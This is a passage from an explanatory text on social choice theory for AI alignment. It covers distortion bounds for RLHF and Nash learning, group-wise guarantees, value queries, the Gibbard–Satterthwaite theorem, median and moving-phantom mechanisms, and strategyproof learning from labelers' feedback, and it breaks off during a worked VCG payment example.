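$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

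Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person picks $y$ over $z$, and the average is over competitors $z from the same pool as the comparisons. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its chance of beating a random competitor. The left-hand side is the same chance as predicted by the fitted scores, and it increases with $r(y)$. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

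Reward models also inherit the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies, which language models constantly produce by rephrasing the same answer. The 23 voters in the discussion of Arrow's theorem gave R 25 points, Q 24 and P 20. If a paraphrase of Q is added and voters split evenly over which version they prefer, R gets 35 points, each version of Q gets 35.5 and P gets 32, so Q wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to a response when many others are close to it, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

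Many developers replace people's answers with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. The 23 voters would then produce a three-way tie.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the responses instead of setting each score separately. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

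A model fitted to comparisons can give the lower score to a response that everyone prefers. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of detail and formality. For 60% of people, a point of detail is worth 5 and a point of formality is worth 1. The other 40% want short, casual replies, so a point of detail is worth −1 to them and a point of formality −5. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses that differ by one point on one feature. In these, 60% of people choose the more detailed response and 60% choose the more formal one, so the best-fitting model gives both features a weight of about 0.41. Now consider a response with one more point of detail and two fewer points of formality than its rival. The majority gains 3 from it and the minority gains 9, but the model scores it 0.41 lower than the rival.

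This couldn't happen if every response could have its own score. Anyone who prefers the rival to a third response also prefers the better response to it, so the better response has a higher Borda score. Collecting more varied comparisons would fix the problem in the example, but not in every case. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the theorem holds even when the developer sees every person's choice between every pair of responses. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, and a unanimous comparison may have little influence on the fit.

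### How mistakes help

Because everyone votes without mistakes, each of the 51 people who barely prefer G has as much influence as each of the 49 who care a lot about H. If people instead choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 5$, those who barely care choose almost at random, while the others nearly always pick H. G then wins only 27% of the comparisons. It wins a majority only if $\beta$ is above about 196, which would require extraordinarily consistent choices.

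Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this helps. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and utilities can differ between people in any way. Everyone has the same $\beta$. The designer sees an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons, possibly only one from each person, and wants the highest average utility. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

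$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. This doesn't grow with the number of options, unlike the older bounds. If people pick a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 only 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. With $\beta = 4.6$, suppose about 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority picks the special response 99% of the time and the majority picks it about 39% of the time, so overall the special response wins half its comparisons. The other responses also beat one another half the time. The designer therefore can't tell which response is special, and with many responses a guess will almost certainly be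 wrong. The special response has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. Lowering the 0.1 and adjusting the size of the minority brings the ratio up to the bound.

If each person answers two or more questions, a rule could check for people who repeatedly pick the same response. The bound still applies to any rule that chooses a response with probability at most $1/m$ when that response loses a majority vote against every other response. Most rules that people consider reasonable meet this condition.

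### Standard reward learning

Without the penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF produces the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$ (about 5.5 at $\beta = 4.6$) and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. They point out that the result also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits one score per model to users' comparisons. The top model on such a ranking could be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

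With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The example that proves this has three responses, called popular, passable and niche. A large majority values the popular response at 1, the passable one at $1/\beta$ and the niche one at 0. A small minority values only the niche response, at 1. Most comparisons people see involve the popular response, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the penalty prevents training from changing that. Training can therefore only choose between passable and niche, whose scores depend mainly on how often each beats the popular response. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes can give the niche response slightly more wins.

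The welfare loss depends strongly on $\beta$. At $\beta = 4.6$, a minority of 4% is enough to make the niche response win, even though the passable response's average utility is about 5 times higher (0.21 compared with 0.04). At $\beta = 10$, about one person in 5,500 is enough, and the passable response's average utility is about 550 times higher. Gölz and colleagues show that if the pairs of responses are not sampled independently, there is no limit to the distortion at any $\beta$.

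*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this result, attributing the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference policy produces. When RLHF uses reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the final training, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If people compare responses drawn from the reference policy, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer using RLHF can therefore avoid the worst cases by choosing the comparison data carefully.

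### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, treats people's comparisons as a game between two policies instead of reducing them to a score for each response. Each policy produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent. Developers approximate such a policy by training a model against versions of itself.

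For one prompt without a penalty, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ over the options such that, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other by majority. No option does so among the 23 voters, since P beats Q by 1 vote, Q beats R by 3 and R beats P by 7. The lottery therefore chooses P with probability 3/11, Q with 7/11 and R with 1/11, which makes its expected majority margin against each option zero. R, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice because its Borda win comes from a large victory over P, the weakest option in that count.

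Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly $D(\beta)$. The proof replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight-line bound. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \beta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Now let the Nash policy $\pi$ play against the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Since $\pi$ wins at least half the time, averaging the inequality over people and responses gives

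$$0 \le \beta\,\big(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi^*)\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)} \le \frac{L}{\ell} = D(\beta)$$

where $W$ is now average utility. The same proof works when both policies must stay within a given distance of the reference policy, because $\pi^*$ is still one of the allowed opponents. The Borda winner only has to do well against an average competitor, so the corresponding proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice and ends up with $D(\beta)^2$.

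| Method | No limit on leaving the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | $D(\beta)$, about $\beta/2$ | $D(\beta)$, about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | Can be exponential in $\beta$ |
| RLHF with clipping and matched data | | Order $\beta$ |

Nash learning doesn't avoid the loss in the opening example. If people answer without mistakes, a majority chooses G over H, so Nash learning gives G all the probability.

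### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A policy that is good on average can still be bad for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that an AI assistant with user accounts often knows something about each user and can tailor its answers accordingly. If every user belonged to exactly one group, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But groups can overlap. One person may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and still gets only one answer. Treating every combination of $K$ groups separately could require $2^K$ policies, each with very little data.

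Their method, GLHF, learns one policy for all the groups. In its more efficient version, it works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a lottery over the responses and a weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the groups to which the user belongs, according to their weights.
3. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks one.
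4. It moves the lotteries of the user's groups towards the winner and away from the loser. Groups whose lotteries already favoured the winner more than the mixture did gain weight.
5. After the last user, it averages the mixtures from all the rounds to get the final policy.

The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, in training and in use. One comparison per person is enough. Under the same Bradley–Terry assumptions as before, each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, approaches at most $D(\beta)$. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving a group's size about doubles the number of people needed in the total sample.

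The guarantee improves when the members of a group agree. Let $W^*$ be the group's average utility under its best single lottery, and let $\mathrm{Res}$ be how much higher that average would be if each member got their own favourite. With enough data, the policy loses at most $(D(\beta)-1)\,\mathrm{Res}$ compared with $W^*$. For example, if $\beta = 4.6$, $W^* = 0.8$ and $\mathrm{Res} = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.07 and the distortion is at most 1.09.

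Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings for training, and measured welfare with the ratings of people left out of training. The six groups included one of everyone and others based on age, gender and coffee expertise. In a second study, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst, when the simulated people made no mistakes.

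| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised average welfare but left the worst group further from its best lottery than random choice did. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so the size of the improvement might differ for other groups. Like the grouping methods described earlier, GLHF can't help the three households while they share one heating system.

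### What a few numbers buy

Another way to reduce the loss is to ask people how much they care. In the opening example, suppose the designer asks everyone what their favourite is worth to them. The answers for G add up to 26 and those for H add up to 49, so the designer picks H.

Amanatidis and colleagues study rules that see everyone's full ranking and can also ask each person a few questions of this kind, which they call value queries. Suppose the designer asks each person how much they value their favourite, adds up the answers for each option, and picks the option with the largest total. Nobody values any option above their favourite, so no option can be worth more to the group than the sum of all the answers. The chosen option has at least $1/m$ of that sum, so the distortion is at most $m$. With $\lambda$ queries per person, about their top $\lambda$ options, the bound falls to $1 +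 (m-1)/\lambda$.

Searching each person's ranking works better. The designer asks what the favourite is worth, then looks for the last option worth at least half as much. To find it, the designer asks about the middle of the ranking and moves up or down depending on the answer. With 100 options, this takes about seven questions. If the designer treats every option between the favourite and this one as worth the same as this one, no estimate is too low by more than a factor of two. Further searches for a quarter, an eighth and so on cover the rest of the ranking. The table gives growth rates, without constant factors, for rules that make no random choices.

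| Value queries per person | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | $m^2$ |
| One | $m$ |
| Order $\log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Order $\log^2 m$ | Constant |

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, reports a conjecture that order $\log m$ queries are enough for constant distortion. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that fewer are not enough, because any rule that makes at most $\lambda$ queries per person has distortion at least $\tfrac{1}{8} m^{1/(3\lambda)}$. But *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) says that even a logarithmic number of queries may be too demanding, and studies what a designer can do with two.

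Households need to answer fewer questions if they can give exact utilities. If A can say that plan X is worth exactly 9 to it, the designer can work out that A's cost weight is 0.9 and calculate A's utility for every other plan. One exact answer per household is enough because there are only two values and everyone agrees on the scores.

The general results don't require people to be so precise. Amanatidis and colleagues show that if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion increases only by a constant factor. A harder problem is that people may answer on different scales, which again changes their person weights by accident. The designer can instead ask whether one option is at least, for example, twice as good as another, which people can answer on their own scale. Amanatidis and colleagues obtain constant distortion from order $\log^2 m$ such questions, but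 they assume that each person's utilities add up to one, so the designer has still chosen a common scale.

### Do worst cases matter?

Distortion measures how badly a rule does in the worst case, so a rule with high distortion may still do well on most real decisions. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the older theory favours plurality, which few social choice theorists would recommend, over the Borda count. They argue that allowing for mistakes makes distortion more useful for choosing between rules.

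The experiments by Brodkey and colleagues provide some evidence about typical losses. At $\beta = 4$, the bound on distortion for Nash learning is about 2.07, but its average distortion for the worst group was 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the answers about the sky. When people made no mistakes, the theory gave no guarantee, but the average distortions were still only 1.28 and 1.36. But these experiments had at most six options, and both the learned policies and the best lotteries had to stay fairly close to random choice, which also kept the ratios small. The experiments didn't test RLHF.

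The ratio also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. If both options in the opening example were worth one more unit to everybody, the totals would be 126 and 174. The group would lose the same 48 units by choosing G, but the ratio would fall from 2.8 to 1.4. A designer who uses distortion to compare rules therefore has to decide what counts as zero welfare.

Some users can also lose a lot when the ratio is low. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are blind and get a utility of 1 if it describes images in words and 0 if it doesn't. The other 95% find the descriptions slightly annoying and get 0.49 with them and 0.51 without. Majority rule removes the descriptions. The average utility falls from 0.52 to 0.48, a ratio of only 1.06, but the blind users' utility falls from 1 to 0.

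## Which rules give people no reason to misstate their weights?

So far, everyone has answered honestly. Suppose the designer asks the three households for their value weights, adds up the utilities those weights imply, and picks the plan with the largest total. Household A's true weight on cost is 0.9, but it reports 1.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if everyone is honest | 16 | 16.5 | 14 |
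| Reported total if A exaggerates | 17 | 16.5 | 13 |

The designer now picks X. A's true utility rises from 5.5 to 9, while the true total falls from 16.5 to 16. C loses the most, because X is worth only 2 to it. C can respond by reporting a cost weight of 0 instead of 0.2, which lowers the reported total for X to 15 and makes Y win again. The group then has the right plan, but two of its three reports are false, and the result depends entirely on B's report.

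A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. People can then be honest without guessing what anyone else will say. Adding up reported utilities is not strategyproof, as A's lie shows. Payments can sometimes fix this, but many systems can't charge the people they serve, so it matters how much a designer can do without payments.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

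Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem applies to a rule that meets these conditions:

1. The rule picks one option on the basis of people's reports, without using chance.
2. At least three options can win.
3. People may rank the options in any order.
4. The rule is strategyproof.

Any such rule has a dictator, meaning a person whose favourite option always wins.

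Asking for exact weights instead of rankings doesn't help. Suppose two reports imply the same ranking but lead to different plans. A household whose honest report leads to the plan it ranks lower would send the other report. A strategyproof rule of this kind can therefore use only the rankings, so it loses welfare in the ways described in the previous section.

A proof for two households, A and C, and three plans shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the first three conditions hold and neither household can ever gain by lying.

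1. Suppose X wins, and one household then changes its ranking without moving any plan from below X to above it. X must still win. If another plan won instead, the household either ranked that plan above X all along, and would have gained by reporting the new ranking earlier, or still ranks it below X, and would gain by going back to the old one.
2. A plan that both households rank first must win. Some pair of rankings makes it win, and by step 1 it keeps winning as both households move it to the top and rearrange the rest.
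3. Suppose A ranks the plans XZY and C ranks them ZXY. Y can't win, because A could report Z as its favourite and get Z by step 2. So either X or Z wins. Say it is X.
4. X still wins if C reports ZYX instead. If Z won, C would have had a reason to send this report in step 3. If Y won, A would again report Z as its favourite. Since X is now at the bottom of C's ranking, step 1 implies that X wins whenever A ranks it first, whatever C reports.
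5. Now suppose A ranks Y first and Z second, and C ranks them the other way round. By the same argument, either A always gets Y when it wants Y most, or C always gets Z when it wants Z most. But C doesn't get Z when A wants X most, so A must always get Y. Comparing Z with Y in the same way shows that A always gets Z too. A is a dictator.

If Z had won in step 3, C would have been the dictator. Step 5 needs a third plan. With only X and Z, the rule "choose X unless both households prefer Z" is strategyproof and has no dictator.

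Allowing rules to use chance slightly widens the choice of strategyproof rules. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over two kinds of rule: those in which one person alone determines the result, and those that can only choose between two fixed options. For example, the building could draw one household's name at random and give everyone that household's favourite plan. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the expected total is 15.5, one point less than Y provides.

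### Preferences with a single peak

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, which isn't true of the energy plans. X and Z are together worth 10 to every household, so at least one of them is worth less than Y, which is worth 5.5. This means no household ranks Y last. With the plans in the order X, Y, Z, each household's utility falls as the choice moves away from its favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

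With single-peaked preferences, the designer can pick the plan that is best for a household with the median cost weight. The median is 0.5 whether A reports 0.9 or 1, so Y wins either way. A can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which could only bring the choice closer to Z, the plan it likes least. The same reasoning applies to C in the opposite direction, and B already gets its favourite plan.

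Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, describe a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that covers all the strategyproof rules for this situation. Suppose $n$ people each report a weight $w_i$ on the first of two values, and each wants the group's weight to be close to their own. A rule that treats people alike and never jumps in response to a small change in the reports is strategyproof if and only if it has the form

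$$w = \mathrm{med}(w_1, \dots, w_n, \alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n)$$

where the designer fixes the numbers $\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n$ in advance. They are known as phantoms, because they act like extra voters whose reports never change. If all the phantoms are at 0.5, they outnumber the real voters and the result is always 0.5. With three voters, two phantoms at 0 and two at 1 cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

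The ordinary median can give a bare majority complete control. If 100 people put all their weight on cost and 99 put it all on carbon, the median weight on cost is 1. Freeman and colleagues show that spreading the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1 instead gives cost a weight of about 0.503, the share of people who chose it. For two values, no other strategyproof rule of this form divides the weight in proportion to support when each person puts all their weight on a single value.

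A median also ignores how much the people on either side of it care. Suppose two households have cost weights of 0.44 and a third has a weight of 1. The median picks Z, which the first two prefer to Y by a tenth of a point. Z gives the group a total utility of 11.2, while X would give it 18.8. Adding up utilities would pick X if everyone were honest, but the two households would gain by reporting 0. Z would then have the largest reported total, and none of the three could gain by changing its report. In this case, a designer who avoids the median because it picks a plan with a lower total may end up with the same plan by adding up utilities.

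### Three or more values

Suppose the households also care about comfort and report weights of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) on cost, carbon and comfort. The median for each value is 0, so the group's weights add up to 0. If they instead report (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), each median is 0.5, so the group's weights add up to 1.5.

Rescaling the medians to add up to one would give people a reason to lie. Suppose two people report (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), and a third has true weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If she is honest, all three medians are 0.4 and the rescaled result is one third for each value. If she reports (0.5, 0, 0.5), the medians become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the rescaled result is about (0.36, 0.29, 0.36), which is closer to her true weights on every value.

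Freeman and colleagues solve this problem by moving the phantoms. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise gradually to 1, at speeds that the designer chooses in advance. At each moment, the mechanism takes the median of the reports and phantoms for each value. The medians rise with the phantoms, and the mechanism stops when they add up to one:

$$w_k = \mathrm{med}\big(f_0(t), \dots, f_n(t),\, w_{1k}, \dots, w_{nk}\big), \qquad \text{with } t \text{ such that } \sum_k w_k = 1$$

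Here $f_0(t), \dots, f_n(t)$ are the positions of the phantoms at time $t$. In one version, the independent markets mechanism, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people report (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the medians add up to one when the phantoms reach 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Value | Reports | Median of the three reports and four phantoms |
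|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Carbon | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 |
| Comfort | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 |

People's reports affect the phantoms' final positions, but nobody can gain by lying to influence them. If the phantoms stayed where honest reports would have put them, a lie could only move each median away from the liar's true weight or leave it unchanged. Let $D$ be the total of these movements. The medians may then no longer add up to one, so the phantoms move to correct them. This correction might bring some medians back towards the liar's true weights, but its total size is at most $D$, so it can't outweigh the harm. In the rescaling example, the independent markets mechanism gives each value one third whether or not the third person lies.

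This argument assumes that people judge a result by how far it is from their own weights, adding up the gaps over all the values:

$$d(w, w_i) = \sum_k |w_k - w_{ik}|$$

Freeman and colleagues had public budgets in mind, where the result is the division of the money. A person who wants 40% for parks may well judge a budget by how close its parks share is to 40%. Value weights are usually used to choose a plan, and a household that cares about the plan can still have a reason to lie about its weights.

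For example, suppose a building must choose among three plans, each of which scores 10 on one value and 0 on the others. Two households put all their weight on cost and two put all of it on carbon. A fifth puts 0.1 on cost, 0.3 on carbon and 0.6 on comfort. If everyone is honest, the independent markets mechanism returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the building breaks ties in favour of cost, the fifth household gets the cost plan, which is worth 1 to it. If it claims to care only about carbon, the result is (0.4, 0.6, 0) and it gets the carbon plan, which is worth 3. The lie increases the distance between the group's weights and the household's true weights from 0.8 to 1.2, but the household gets a plan it prefers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that under this rule some household must be able to gain by lying in some case, since a household can rank these three plans in any order.

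Truthful mechanisms of this kind also force a choice between fairness and efficiency. In the example with the table, moving 0.1 of the weight from comfort to carbon would bring the result closer to the second person's weights and leave it exactly as far from the other two's. The independent markets mechanism therefore isn't Pareto efficient. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one moving-phantom mechanism is Pareto efficient. It raises the phantoms one at a time and minimises the total distance to everyone's weights, but it favours majorities, as the ordinary median does. If every family wants the whole education budget for its own local school, this mechanism gives everything to the largest district. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategyproof mechanisms that don't use moving phantoms. They had hoped these would be fairer, but proved that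 the known limits on how close moving phantoms can come to a fair share apply to all mechanisms that are truthful, treat all people alike and all values alike, and respond continuously to the reports.

### Strategic feedback for language models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training AI systems on people's comparisons. Each of $k$ people, called labelers, compares $n$ pairs of responses that the designer has chosen. A labeler's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ features of a response, and the weights can be negative. Labelers answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their true weights if they are honest and different weights if they are strategic. The designer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

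Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about warmth. One response scores 0.5 on both features, while a second scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first response has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail, the reported totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the second response wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for a method that maximizes the lowest utility instead of the average.

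A single liar can do far more damage by exploiting a feature nobody cares about. Suppose all labelers but one mildly want accurate responses. The remaining labeler wants something that only a useless response contains, and only in a trace amount. That response is also full of emojis. If this labeler pretends to love emojis as much as the method allows, the useless response wins and average welfare falls almost to zero. The lie works because the method lets one labeler claim to care as much as all the others together. If everyone's weights had to have the same length, the lie would fail with three or more labelers.

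However, equal scales don't solve the general problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They turn an election into a learning problem in which each labeler values their favourite response at 1, their next choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either have a dictator or choose from only two responses. With ten labelers, a dictator's favourite may be worth 1 in total when another response is worth almost 10. Picking a labeler at random is no better. If all ten have different favourites but the same second choice, the winner is worth about 1 in total and the shared second choice almost 10.

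### A median of learned weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption: the designer can adjust the average level of each feature without affecting the others. They propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's answers.
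2. It draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the answers.
3. It considers every way of choosing one set of weights from each region, and takes the median for each feature.
4. It scores each policy by its average utility under whichever of these medians is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the best score.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. It can adjust each feature freely, so it raises a feature as far as possible when the median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible when the median is negative. Each feature is therefore decided by a separate majority vote between these two outcomes, and a labeler who wants more of a feature gains nothing by overstating or understating their weight.

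With real data, the estimates contain errors. A labeler who slightly prefers formal responses might come out as slightly preferring informal ones, and can reduce this risk by exaggerating. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of average welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^*\, k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

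Here $\kappa$ is larger when a labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the algorithm might choose, and $\kappa^*$ measures the same thing for the best policy alone. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the most that anyone can gain by lying. But the second part of the welfare bound grows with the number of labelers, so if that number doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant. The welfare guarantee still holds if labelers exaggerate in the way just described, because overstating a preference without reversing it only makes the sign of the estimate more reliable.

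The first part of the welfare bound comes from using the median instead of the mean. In the March 2025 version, the proof assumes the two are close when there are many labelers. This holds if people's weights are spread evenly around the mean, but can fail if they are skewed. In the earlier example of image descriptions, the weights on descriptions are 1 for the 5% of users who are blind and −0.02 for everyone else. The mean is positive and the median is negative however many users there are, so the algorithm would remove the descriptions, as majority rule did.

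The March 2025 version contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs with real labelers. The assumption about features is also hard to satisfy, because features often trade off against each other. A response can't easily become more detailed without becoming longer, and any of the three energy plans that saves more money than another also saves less carbon.

### Learning from people's own work

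The designer could instead watch what people do when their choices have real consequences for them. An assistance game is a model in which a robot helps a person and learns what they want by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people. Each person first works for themselves and keeps the results, while the robot watches and infers what everyone wants. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities.

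Suppose each household first runs its own flat on a plan of its choice, and the system then picks a plan for the whole building. Household $i$ chooses its own plan $x$ to maximise

$$\beta\, u_i(x) + u_i(\text{plan the system picks})$$

where $\beta$ now stands for how much the first period matters to the household compared with the second. A household that runs its flat on a plan it doesn't want, in order to mislead the system, has to live with that plan for a while. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is large enough, nobody gains by misleading the robot, whatever method the robot uses to learn. It is enough that

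$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

where $M$ is the most that the robot's choice could be worth to anyone, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. A person who misleads the robot then loses at least $\beta\gamma$ from their own work and can gain at most $M$.

For the households, $M$ is 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the size of B's preference for Y, so $\beta$ must be above 18. This is stricter than necessary because B has little to lose by lying but also little to gain. Calculating each household's possible gain and loss separately shows that any $\beta$ above 2.4 is enough. If the shared plan will last a year, about two and a half years of separate plans would remove any reason to misstate weights.

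Giving voters even a small stake in their own choices reduces their incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on three options, the robot breaks ties at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her 0.4. If she also receives the option she votes for, an honest vote is worth 0.83 to her, compared with 0.8 for the lie. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie from one third to one ninth.

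The condition is hardest to meet when the robot is most useful. $\beta$ is very small for a system that watches someone for an afternoon and then acts for years. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) prove that the limits of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply again in that case. They also calculate how many rounds of their own work people need before serious lying no longer benefits them. For example, if a person's best option is worth 0.5 and the next best is worth 0.4, the person needs more than 50 rounds for each robot action to guarantee that they choose honestly at least 90% of the time. People who are nearly indifferent between their best options need many more.

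People's own work also reveals only their favourites, so the system couldn't tell A from a household with a cost weight of 0.56. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the largest total, but neither person would choose it for themselves. To learn more, the robot can let people choose repeatedly but carry out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Impatient people will then go through the options in order of preference, which gives the robot their complete rankings. With $m$ options, it can use these rankings to guarantee a distortion of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$, close to the best that rules using rankings can do.

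### How often do people misreport?

Most of these results are theorems, and none of the studies measured how often real people misstate their priorities. Fickinger and colleagues also ran simulations in a small grid world with two people, one of whom strategically exaggerated how much they liked some things. Honesty became worthwhile for that person only when $\beta$ was above about 100. A program could work out the best lie very quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation wouldn't protect a system from people with the right software or from AI agents that report on their behalf.

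Fickinger and colleagues use the chatbot Tay as a real-world example. They argue that users would not have taught it to be offensive if it had learned from their work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for whoever writes them. This is plausible, but people also write what their employers want to read, so the chatbot could have learned a different false picture of what they value. Tay shows that a few people will manipulate a system for fun when lying has no consequences for them. It is weak evidence about how households would behave when choosing an energy plan, or about paid labelers, who may not care how the model turns out.

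The household example suggests why exaggeration might be common even though it rarely works. If A knows only that the other two households' cost weights are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reporting 1 instead of 0.9 gets A a better plan about 11% of the time and never a worse one. With hundreds of households, the lie would be much less likely to change the result but would still carry no risk. B wants the compromise, so it would need to know which way the others lean before it could lie usefully. A designer who adds up reported weights should therefore expect misreports mostly from people with strong priorities. Many reports of exactly 0 or 1 would be a warning sign, although some people do care about only one thing.

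Designers can also search for profitable lies before they use a rule, but a failed search isn't strong evidence that none exist. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this problem in auctions run by neural networks. Developers train the network to limit how much bidders can gain by lying, and estimate that gain by having a program look for the best lie. If the program searches badly, the auction looks truthful during training even though bidders who search harder can find a profitable lie.

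## What do payments and other incentives buy?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that can't charge anybody. Suppose the three households can pay, and each values one point of utility at €10, so we can count payments in points. The designer can then use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), developed between 1961 and 1973. It picks the plan with the highest total reported utility and charges each household an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

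Without A, for example, the designer would pick Z, which is worth 13 to B and C together. With A, the designer picks Y, which is worth 11 to them, so A pays 2.

| Household | Best plan for the other two | Its value to them | Value of Y to them | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | 13 | 11 | 2 |
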